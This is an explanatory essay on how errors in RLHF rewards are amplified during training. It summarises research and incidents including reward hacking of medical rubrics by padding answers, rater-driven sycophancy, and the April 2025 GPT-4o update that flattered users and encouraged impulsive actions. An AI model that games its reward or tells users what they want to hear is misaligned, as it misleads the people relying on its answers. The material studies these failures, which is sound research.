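The correct rubric score is what a perfect judge would give by following the rubric exactly. A better judge can reduce only the gap between the score given and the correct rubric score. If the rubric rewards the wrong thing, even a perfect judge passes the designers' mistake on to the policy.

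In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two parts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric, and changed only the judge. On medical criteria, the weak judge agreed with a panel of three leading models 82.9% of the time, and the strong judge 92.1%.

The strong judge made the first part much smaller. At each checkpoint, the researchers took the medical criteria that the policy's judge newly marked as satisfied and measured what share the whole panel rejected. That share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

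But the answers still got worse. When panel members compared medical answers using the rubric, they preferred the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

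The rubrics help to explain this. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, such as facts, warnings and formatting. Less than 9% went to checking that claims were true or that something was absent. Even with an accurate judge, the policy could raise its score by adding material that met more criteria.

Improving the judge still cut the loss in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The remaining loss can't all be attributed to the rubric, since the strong judge also made mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues note that the panel may share blind spots with the judges, that they trained only one model per setting, and that their analysis of the rubrics shows correlation, not causation.

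*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) disputes the explanation, arguing that the main fault is adding up the criteria, because a policy can then make up for missing the most important one by meeting several easy ones. In its experiments with Qwen3-4B, ordinary rubric training raised the medical rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1. The score on separate criteria written by physicians, which test whether the answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model produced more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

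The researchers then kept the wording of every criterion and changed only how the criteria were combined. Giving credit for a group of criteria only if the answer met all of them raised the physicians' score to 34.9. Having the judge read the whole list and give one overall score raised it to 36.7. Halving the maximum answer length barely helped. How the criteria were combined caused part of the damage, but these changes recovered less than 40% of the loss, so missing criteria and other causes may explain the rest. In science, combining the same criteria differently helped much less.

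Either way, the mistake is in the rubric, so checking the judge against the rubric would not have revealed it. Mahmoud and colleagues detected the loss by asking for comparisons without the rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* detected it by using physicians' criteria that were not used in training.

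## How does a slight bias among raters become a strong habit in the model?

The rubric can introduce a consistent error, and so can the taste of the people who compare responses. Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise, and adds that they think it does. It doesn't, but raters who find agreement a little more pleasant will sometimes prefer the response that confirms the mistake. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces this bias from the raters through the reward model to the policy.

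### From raters' choices to a reward gap

Raters can reveal a taste for agreement only when they compare an agreeing response with a correcting one. Shapira and colleagues call this a mixed pair, and summarise the raters' choices on a prompt x with the *mixed-pair bias statistic*:

B(x) = E[log(P(y₁ beats y₀) / P(y₀ beats y₁))]

Here y₁ is an agreeing response, y₀ is a correcting one, and the average is over mixed pairs that the base policy would write. The ratio inside the logarithm is the odds that raters choose agreement, so B(x) is the average log-odds of that choice.

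In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that a rater chooses one response over another equal the difference between their scores. If the raters' choices fit that model and the reward model learns them exactly, then B(x) is the *reward gap*, the average score of agreeing responses minus that of correcting ones. A positive B(x) means the reward favours agreement. If raters prefer agreement 60 to 40 in every mixed pair, the gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

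Because the statistic averages log-odds, agreeing responses can win most comparisons and still have a negative gap. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses win 60% of the time, but the other 10% are so blatantly wrong that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing responses then win 54% of comparisons overall, but the very low log-odds of the blatantly wrong ones bring the gap down to about −0.09.

Raters can favour the response that agrees with the user, whichever side of a debate the user is on, so the bias doesn't cancel when a dataset includes users from both sides. The reward model then learns to reward agreement itself.

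Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might do this because they prefer a response that seems supportive, even if they don't share the user's belief, or because they share the misconception. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who writes a prompt also rates the responses. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested this conjecture.

### When optimisation strengthens the habit

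Let g(y) be 1 if a response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. From the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which weights each response by exp(β·r), Shapira and colleagues derive the change in the rate of agreement:

change in E[g] = Cov(g, exp(β·r)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the base policy's responses, and Z is their average weight. If agreeing responses have above-average weights, the covariance is positive and optimisation makes agreement more common. Below-average weights make it rarer. The theorem holds for any behaviour with a bounded measure.

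For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the result is simpler. Optimisation multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, where m₁ is the average weight of agreeing responses and m₀ is the average weight of correcting ones.

When β is small, the change is approximately β · p(1 − p) · (reward gap), where p is the base policy's rate of agreement. The sign of B(x) then determines its direction. If the base policy nearly always corrects the user, p(1 − p) is close to zero, so a model that assigns high probability to the correct facts changes little.

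Stronger optimisation gives more weight to the highest-scoring responses, so the average gap can have the opposite sign to the change in agreement. In the example with the blatantly wrong responses, the gap is slightly negative, but training at β = 5 multiplies the odds of agreement by about 6.8. This happens because training removes the bad agreeing responses and promotes the other agreeing ones.

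The reverse can also happen. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and 10% are excellent and score 3. Agreement has the higher average score, so weak optimisation makes it more common. At β = 2, however, the excellent corrections gain so much weight that the odds of agreement fall to less than a fifth of their starting value.

### From 60 to 40 to a 65% habit

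In the simplest case, all agreeing responses get one score and all correcting responses get another. If raters prefer agreement 60 to 40, the scores differ by ln 1.5. At β = 5, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(5 × ln 1.5), which is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. A base policy that agrees 20% of the time has odds of 0.25. Training raises them to about 1.9, so the policy agrees about 65% of the time.

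The table gives the final rate of agreement for other preferences and optimisation strengths, always starting from 20%.

| Raters choosing agreement | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 14% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 52% | 21% | 27% | 36% |
| 55% | 23% | 41% | 65% |
| 60% | 27% | 65% | 94% |

At β = 1, the policy applies the raters' odds once. At higher values, it applies them several times, so a preference that is hard to notice among raters can become obvious in the model. The first row shows the same process working against agreement.

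This example also shows how biases from different stages multiply. They add in the reward, which is measured in log-odds, so they multiply the odds. Suppose the reward model also overrates a warm tone, and this gives agreeing responses another 0.2 points. At β = 5, that bias alone would multiply the odds of agreement by e, or about 2.7, and raise agreement from 20% to 40%. Together with the raters' bias, it would multiply the odds by 7.6 × 2.7, or about 21, and raise agreement to 84%.

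A bias in the opposite direction contributes a factor below 1, so biases can offset each other even though their factors multiply. If the reward model underrated the warm tone by the same amount, the combined factor would be 2.8 and the policy would agree 41% of the time.

Best-of-N selection behaves somewhat differently because it uses only the ranking of the scores. If every response that agreed with the user scored higher than every response that corrected them, the best of ten responses would agree 89% of the time, however small the gap. In practice the two groups' scores overlap, which weakens the effect. Shapira and colleagues prove a corresponding theorem for this method, in which the weight is U^(N−1), where U is the share of base responses that score no higher than the given one.

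### Optimisation moves behaviour in both directions

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using questions from SycophancyEval, a test set built partly from general-knowledge quizzes. In some prompts the user suggests an answer, and in others the user doubts the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user's view and 64 with an instruction to be accurate and correct mistakes. They scored all 128 with open reward models trained on human comparisons, ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

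On most prompts, corrections had a higher average score than responses that agreed with the user. Agreeing responses scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all the reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The researchers then split the prompts by the direction of this tilt and applied best-of-N to ordinary responses from a different language model. As N grew, sycophancy became more common on prompts with a positive tilt and less common on those with a negative one. Optimisation can therefore correct a habit as readily as strengthen it, depending on the direction of the tilt.

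Part of this result follows from the setup, since Shapira and colleagues used the same reward model to measure the tilt and choose the winners. The more informative finding is that a tilt measured on responses written to specification predicted what happened to another model's ordinary responses. They also found that a PPO-trained version of that second model was more sycophantic than the model it started from. This is weaker evidence for the theory because they used an existing public model, apparently not trained with the reward models they measured.

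The figure of 30 to 40% is also uncertain. The two instructions may have produced different styles, and a reward model that favours an encouraging tone would then seem to favour agreement. The experiment didn't control for length or the strength of the sentiment. Some prompts also contain no real misconception, such as one that asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

### Subtracting the bias from the reward

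If optimisation amplifies a reward gap, designers can try to remove the gap before training. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the score of every response that endorses a false belief:

λ = max{0, (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀)}

In the 60-to-40 example, λ is ln 1.5. The penalty cancels the reward gap and leaves the policy agreeing 20% of the time, as it did before training. Where the reward already favours correction, λ is zero and training can still reduce sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues prove that the corrected policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would produce, among all policies no more sycophantic than the base policy. It therefore preserves as much as possible of the effect of ordinary training, although the penalty doesn't remove any sycophancy the base policy already had.

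A separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of resources and might not carry over to new prompts, so the researchers also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. Either version needs a detector that recognises both the false belief and agreement with it. The detector makes errors, and the policy may learn to exploit them, for example by implying agreement without stating it. The researchers didn't test their correction, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N.

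The theory also assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to fit them, and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. If the raters' choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, B(x) can have the wrong sign. In one constructed case with four responses, B(x) is about +0.32, while the learned reward gap is about −0.07.

Shapira and colleagues prove that the sign is still right if B(x) is larger than ε/[δ(1 − δ)], where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting the raters' choice probabilities on mixed pairs, and all those probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With δ = 0.1, a 60-to-40 preference meets this condition only if the average error is below about 3.6 percentage points. This is demanding for a small bias, but the sign may be right even when the condition fails.

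### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The rollout finished on 25 April, and the company began a full rollback three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

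OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed the handling of memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable responses.

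An example with invented numbers, since OpenAI published none, shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores agreement 0.4 points below correction, while user feedback scores it 0.6 points above. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight, the combined gap is −0.3, and training at β = 5 reduces a 20% rate of agreement to about 5%. If the two signals have equal weight and their scores stay the same, the gap is +0.1, and training raises the rate to 29%.

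On this account, opposite biases offset each other until the weights changed. Testing each change alone could miss this, because the combined gap might stay negative after any single change but become positive after all of them together.

Tests of the finished model didn't stop the release either. The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations for approving releases tracked sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. But those trials relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up feedback that the update used as a reward, so they probably had the same bias. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI acknowledges that it was wrong to release the update anyway.

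The case is consistent with the theory but doesn't confirm it. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so we can't tell how much of the shift came from the new reward signal.

### Could working conditions bias raters together?

Raters' judgement may also shift with their working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that prolonged stress, such as from repeated exposure to disturbing material, leads raters to favour responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. Raters often work for the same contractors on similar schedules, so many could shift in the same direction.

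If a share f of the labels comes from raters in this state, and the state changes their probability of choosing a response by δ, the overall preference shifts by f × δ. In one illustration, f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, which moves an even preference from 50% to 53%. This gives a reward gap of about 0.12, which at β = 5 would raise a habit's frequency from 20% to 31%.

Averaging the raters' judgments wouldn't remove this shift, even if they judged independently, because it is a consistent bias. Correlation between raters wouldn't change the size of the shift but would make it harder to measure. For example, with 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the average is only about as precise as one from 48 independent raters.

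This is still a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present no measurements of such a shift, and nobody has directly measured the correlation among raters in this kind of work. Most evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, not from people who compare model responses. The most direct test would check whether raters' preferences change as their exposure to distressing material grows, but it requires the companies' private records.

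Outsiders could check whether models are unusually validating in response to prompts about distress but not neutral ones. That pattern wouldn't establish the cause, since a company might have chosen the style deliberately.

### A taste for familiar text

Raters may also prefer text simply because it is familiar. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this *typicality bias* and argues that it is a major cause of *mode collapse*, in which a model keeps giving the same few answers. In the paper's example, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee tells the same joke each time.

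They use the base policy's own probabilities to measure how typical a response is, and write the learned reward as

r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α · log π0(y|x)

where r_true is the true reward and α is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term that depends only on the prompt and has no effect on the policy.) Inserting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

π\*(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x)^γ · exp(β · r_true(x,y)), with γ = 1 + αβ

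Without the bias, γ is 1, and responses with equal true reward keep their original proportions. With it, γ is above 1, and probability shifts from the rarer responses to the more common ones. Suppose the base policy tells three equally good jokes with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. At γ = 2, the most common joke rises to 66%, and at γ = 5 it rises to 92%. A slight bias matters most when many answers are equally good, as in creative writing, because the true reward doesn't favor any of them.

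The researchers used 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, to test whether raters found more typical responses more helpful. Both responses in each pair had the same correctness score. The researchers estimated α at 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another. A difference of one standard deviation in typicality multiplied the odds of a higher helpfulness rating by 1.42 to 1.47.

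These estimates use the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, so we can't use the measured α directly to calculate γ. But we can treat the odds as we did in the sycophancy example. If a reward model learned this taste exactly, training at β = 5 would multiply the odds between two such responses by 1.42⁵ to 1.47⁵, or roughly 6 to 7.

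The measured effect may also include real differences in quality. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity or completeness, and *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) points out that improbable text is often defective. In a second test reported in *Verbalized Sampling*, which didn't control for quality at all, five base models gave the preferred response a higher probability in 52 to 62% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset.

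Later work disagrees about how much of mode collapse comes from preferences. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which models kept their diversity during supervised fine-tuning, where they imitate example responses, and lost it when they learned from preferences. This fits typicality bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites evidence that some model families lose most of their diversity during supervised fine-tuning instead. Bias in the ratings can't explain that loss, because the model hasn't learned from any ratings yet.

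Skobelev and colleagues also found that models can be too varied as well as too repetitive. They compared how often two responses matched in the model's output and in human data. On survey questions, three of four instruction-tuned models gave matching responses 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. On programming tasks, some models were initially more varied than the human solutions. Fine-tuning on enough human examples moved both kinds of model towards the human level. But this experiment used supervised fine-tuning, and Skobelev and colleagues accept that collecting more preference data would not remove the effects of biased preferences.

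*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) attributes the immediate problem to how tuned models choose an answer. When every option should have been equally likely, the models gave the same one more than 94% of the time. The paper links this to instruction tuning rather than to raters' tastes specifically, though both could contribute.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to ask the model for several responses with their probabilities, which made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one response at a time. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this worked about as well as asking for all the answers, and sometimes worse. That result casts doubt on the need for stated probabilities but doesn't show whether raters prefer familiar text. Both methods recover answers the model rarely gives when asked for only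 one, so training made those answers less likely without erasing them.

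## Do errors grow or shrink over repeated rounds of training?

A reward pipeline is often a loop. Developers fine-tune new models on text that earlier models wrote, and they retrain reward models on comparisons between the current policy's responses. An uncorrected error from one round can therefore enter the next round's data.

Suppose the reward is slightly higher for responses with a certain verbal habit, and one round of training doubles the odds that a response contains it. If the next round uses the same reward and starts from the trained policy, with the KL penalty also measured from that policy, the odds double again. At that rate, a habit that starts in 1% of responses reaches 24% after five rounds and 91% after ten. In general, k rounds at optimisation strength β have the same effect as one round at kβ.

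Fresh feedback can push back. Let h be how far the log-odds of the habit have risen above their starting level. If each round of feedback removes a share c of that rise and training then adds a, the rise changes according to

h(next round) = (1 − c) · h + a

and it settles at a/c. With doubling, a is ln 2. If feedback removes half of the rise each round, the odds settle at four times their starting level, and the habit levels off at about 4% of responses. If feedback removes only a tenth, the habit still climbs to 91%. Without any feedback, nothing stops it.

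### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how the company's models came to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked OpenAI to include them in the check. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

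Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found them concentrated in responses from ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. Its system prompt asked for a playful mentor who undercuts pretension. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions, about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT.

The prompt alone could explain part of this gap, so OpenAI also examined the rewards. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

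OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the habit also appeared without the prompt. During training, creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. We would expect this for a rare word if training multiplied its odds by about the same factor whatever the prompt.

The habit could also pass from one model to the next. The policy used the words more often in its training outputs, and some model outputs became examples for supervised fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics too, although most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

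OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality and still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction to its Codex prompt to suppress these mentions.

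OpenAI measured the word counts, the reward's preference, the parallel rise in the two conditions and the presence of the words in later data. From these it inferred that the reward caused the habit and that reused outputs helped to spread it. It didn't publish a training run that changed only the reward or only the fine-tuning data. The 76.2% figure shows how often the reward favoured creature outputs, but not by how much. Those outputs may also have been more playful in other ways.

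The parallel rise is good evidence that the habit spread between contexts. The evidence that it spread through fine-tuning data is weaker, because GPT-5.5 may have picked up the habit from training on the same faulty reward rather than from older outputs.

### Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of RLHF, mostly with eight random seeds per setting. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model chose the better response in each pair, in place of human raters. The researchers then trained a new, much smaller reward model on these choices and trained a 410-million-parameter policy against it.

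Overoptimisation tended to shrink from round to round. In the first round, the true reward became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the true reward stayed positive at that divergence if each round's policy started afresh. The gains became small after the third round.

Results depended heavily on the starting point for each round's policy. Restarting every round from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable choice. When the researchers continued from the previous round's policy instead, it overoptimised again in the second round and didn't recover. Its average true reward did not rise above zero in the last two rounds, even though the reward models had learned from new comparisons. Starting partway between the previous round's initial and final policies gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

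Reward models did best when trained on all the comparisons collected so far, partly because they had up to four times as much data. But reward models trained on only the newest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first-round model, so quantity can't explain the whole improvement. The new comparisons covered responses that the policy had learned to exploit, which were missing from the first reward model's training data. Averaging the reward models from different rounds helped little, except when the models were larger.

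The simulated rater defined the true reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether a loop can also correct the raters' biases. If raters slightly prefer responses that agree with the user, each new batch of comparisons will repeat that preference.

*Alignment Tampering* (2026) tests a harder case, in which the initial preference data favours a bias. In each new round, GPT-4.1 ranked four responses to each of 2,560 new prompts. The researchers added these rankings to the old data, trained a new reward model and restarted training from the initial policy. The bias grew about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first. Its growth slowed in the fourth round and was largely suppressed only in the fifth. The researchers found a trade-off between reducing the bias and keeping the responses good.

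When nearly all of a policy's responses share a habit, comparisons between them also provide little evidence against it, because few pairs are mixed, with the habit in only one response. If a share p of responses have the habit, a random pair is mixed with probability 2p(1 − p). At p = 50%, 1,000 comparisons contain about 500 mixed pairs, but at 99% they contain about 20. Older comparisons or responses from other models can provide more mixed pairs.

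### When the policy shapes its own judge

Retraining can even reinforce an error, according to Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. The policy writes the responses from which the next reward model learns, so a change in the policy also changes the future reward. A policy that took this into account would maximise its current score plus a term for the effect of its responses on later scores. In the researchers' simplest approximation, that term is proportional to

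−(r(x,y) − U(x,y)) · ‖∇r(x,y)‖²

where r is the reward model's score, U is the true reward and ‖∇r‖² measures how strongly the score changes when the reward model trains on that response. If the response is overrated, the term is negative, because honest feedback would lower its score. Ordinary RLHF leaves this term out, so the policy pursues overrated responses for as long as their scores stay high.

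Retraining should then lower those scores and end the problem, but it can fail if the reward model is too simple to represent the true reward, since correcting its score for one kind of response can distort its scores for others. Gauthier and colleagues simulated a policy as a point in a ten-dimensional space and retrained a small neural network on the policy's last 50 samples. Under ordinary training, the policy moved towards the best point and then drifted away, but with the extra term it reached that point. The drift was most likely when the network was too small, and a larger network substantially improved ordinary training.

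They also tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B over 500 rounds and compared the resulting models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Excluding ties, the corrected model beat the ordinary one 63% of the time. But this correction used the simulated rater's true preferences to select responses, which ordinary training could not do. A fairer version, which estimated the error from how scores changed between successive reward models, won 55% of the time. Both results show that the correction helped, but they don't show that the ordinary model got worse over the rounds.

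These results may differ from Wolf and colleagues' because the loops were built differently. Their most reliable loop kept every comparison and restarted the policy. The simulated loop stored only 50 samples and carried the policy forward, so it could lose old corrections while the policy still had its old mistakes.

### Where a chain of learners ends up

Some loops receive no outside feedback. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) analysed one such loop, a chain of learners, to explain how languages change over generations. Each learner sees data from the previous learner, infers which language produced it, and generates data for the next. The learner's *prior* is the probability it gives each language before seeing any data. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to give a *posterior*.

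If learners choose a language at random in proportion to its posterior probability, the chain ends at their shared prior. The first learner's language affects the data only once, whereas the prior affects every generation. To see why the chain then stays there, suppose the languages h already follow the prior. The data d then occur with the probabilities P(d) that the prior predicts, and averaging the posterior over them gives the prior back:

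Σ P(h|d) · P(d) = P(h), summed over all possible data d

In Griffiths and Kalish's example, two languages use the same word for different objects but agree on half of the objects that learners encounter. Each learner observes one object and whether the speaker says the word, and speakers make mistakes 5% of the time. The first language has a prior probability of 60%. If the chain begins with a speaker of the second language, the next learner has a 36% chance of choosing the first, according to their formula. That chance rises to 50% after two generations and 56% after three, then approaches 60%.

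The outcome changes if learners always pick the most probable language. The first language then ends up with a probability of 95%. Half the time the evidence can't distinguish the languages, so the learner chooses the one the prior favours. Any prior between 50% and 95% leads to the same result, so a very weak preference can become as dominant as a strong one.

The theory assumes that all learners have the same prior and learning method, that each sees only the previous learner's output, and that they know how languages produce data. It also requires that the chain can move between languages. Griffiths and Kalish warn that selection could easily disrupt their result, and reward training selects outputs by design. Fresh human labels also add information from outside the chain, and a policy that continues from the previous round doesn't return to a fixed prior.

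*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) adds selection to the theory by studying learners that pick the most probable hypothesis after a task has ruled out unsuitable ones. Over many generations, the chain settles on a peak of the prior among the remaining hypotheses. A good filter can therefore remove a harmful bias, but the chain still loses variety. If two acceptable writing styles differ slightly in prior probability, the less likely one can disappear.

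What the filter selects for also matters. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, ran ten generations of self-training with LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, each time fine-tuning the original base model on the previous generation's text. One measure tracked whether sentences with similar meanings had similar grammatical forms. Without a filter, this score peaked at 0.47 in the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. They prevented the decline by keeping the 70% of the text that another model scored highest on tests of question answering, consistency and summarisation, but not by keeping a random 70%.

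### Replacing old data or keeping it

Developers can also change what each generation learns from. Repeated training on a model's own outputs can cause *model collapse*, in which rare kinds of output disappear and variety shrinks. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares loops that add to the old data each round with loops that replace it.

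One mathematical model fits a normal distribution to n samples, draws n new samples from the fit, and repeats. If the new samples replace the old ones, random sampling errors accumulate and the variance eventually falls to zero. In one dimension with n = 100, the typical variance shrinks by about 1% per round, leaving about 37% of the original after 100 rounds.

If each round's samples join all the earlier ones, the expected variance settles at a fraction

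sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

of its original value, or about 98% for n = 100. Each new batch is a smaller share of the growing pool, so its sampling error does less damage. The expected loss in round k is only 1/(nk²) of the remaining variance, and these losses add up to a small total even over unlimited rounds.

That protection fails if the loop selects new samples for their closeness to a fixed target. Qiao and colleagues prove that the average then moves to the target and the variance falls to zero, even though the pool still contains all the original data. The original data become an ever smaller share of the pool, and the selected samples don't reproduce their variety. Accumulation does slow the collapse, so that the variance falls as a power law in the number of rounds, t. If it falls as 1/√t, for example, halving it takes four times as many rounds.

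This model is meant to cover best-of-N selection, so the result is relevant to rewards. A training loop can keep every old response and still converge on whatever its reward scores highest. If those scores are wrong, the older data only delay the error.

Qiao and colleagues tested ways of selecting training images for image generators, using reference sets that overrepresented some kinds of image. In each round, they added the selected images to a pool and trained on a fixed-size sample from it. After ten rounds on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, three standard selection methods scored between 0.35 and 0.47 for diversity, compared with 0.48 for random selection. Two methods that combined information from several reference sets scored 0.57 and 0.58. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, even the standard methods preserved more diversity than random selection. Using a skewed reference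 was therefore sometimes better than selecting at random, but the methods that combined reference sets did best on all three datasets tested.

Keeping old data may also preserve variety without stopping a bias from growing. *Bias Amplification* (Wang, 2025) found that when GPT-2 was repeatedly trained on its own output, its text leaned further and further to the political right. The bias kept growing even when measures such as keeping old data reduced model collapse. Different sets of neurons were associated with the two problems, which suggests that they have different causes. Developers who monitor only the variety of a model's outputs could therefore miss a growing bias.

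### What makes a loop correct itself

A loop corrects an error only if the feedback contains information that the faulty reward lacks. Wolf and colleagues' simulated rater could reveal the reward model's mistakes because it judged responses by the true reward. In the goblin case, the useful information came from complaints, staff reports and word counts, none of which was part of the Nerdy reward.

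The policy must also be able to respond to the correction. Suppose a habit has grown from 1% to 99.9% of responses. To bring it back to 1%, training has to cut its odds by a factor of about 100,000. At β = 5, that requires a reward gap of 2.3 points against the habit. Restarting from the base policy returns the habit to 1% immediately, and the new reward then only has to avoid favouring it. This works only if the base policy doesn't have the habit, so developers also have to keep it out of the fine-tuning examples.

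Finally, developers have to make the correction before the next round begins. OpenAI removed the faulty reward and filtered the data once it had found the cause, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then.

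## Can the pretrained model matter more than the reward?

Even with a faulty reward, training can only reinforce responses that the policy writes, and at first the policy writes what it learned in pretraining and fine-tuning. This is the basis of the third view, that reward training mostly selects among behaviours the base model already has. On this view, a reward error can make the selection worse but can't create a behaviour from nothing, so errors in the pipeline matter less than they seem to.

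### How far a bounded reward can move a policy

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty makes this argument precise. It multiplies the base policy's probability for each response by exp(β·r)/Z. If every reward lies between 0 and R, then exp(β·r) is at most exp(βR). Z is the base policy's average of exp(β·r), which is at least 1 because no reward is negative. So

π\*(y|x) / π0(y|x) ≤ exp(βR)

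and no response can become more than exp(βR) times as likely as before. At βR = 5 the limit is about 148. A response that starts with a probability of one in a million can rise to at most 148 in a million, or about 1 in 6,700. A broken judge could give that response full marks and everything else nothing, and users would still almost never see it.

The limit also applies to habits and strategies, whose probability is the total probability of all the responses that show them. A habit's frequency increases most if every response that shows it scores R and every other response scores 0. The table gives the habit's final frequency in that worst case.

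| Starting frequency | βR = 5 | βR = 10 | βR = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.015% | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5% | 69% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 60% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

The protection is strong at βR = 5 but nearly gone at βR = 20, the value for a reward between 0 and 1 with a KL penalty weight of 0.05.

Sampling adds another limit. The formula describes an ideal policy that accounts for every possible response, but a real algorithm learns only from the responses it draws. A run that draws 100,000 responses has about a 10% chance of including a one-in-a-million response. If the response never appears, no reward can reinforce it directly, although training on similar responses may make it more likely.

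Developers often remove these limits. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) notes that reinforcement learning in practice may not use a KL penalty, and without one there is no ceiling. Updates then compound over long training, because each starts from the latest policy. Even if clipping held every update to a 20% increase in a token's probability, 76 updates could multiply that probability by a million. Longer runs also sample more responses and so find rarer ones. With a penalty, more training only brings the policy closer to the ceiling, unless developers reset the reference policy during training. If they reset it after each round, three rounds at βR = 5 can raise a habit's probability from one in a million to 77%.

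### Random rewards that raised test scores

The best-known evidence for the third view comes from rewards that contain no information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths questions with GRPO and decided each response's reward by a coin toss. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label by 24.1, and rewarding any answer in the requested format by 13.8.

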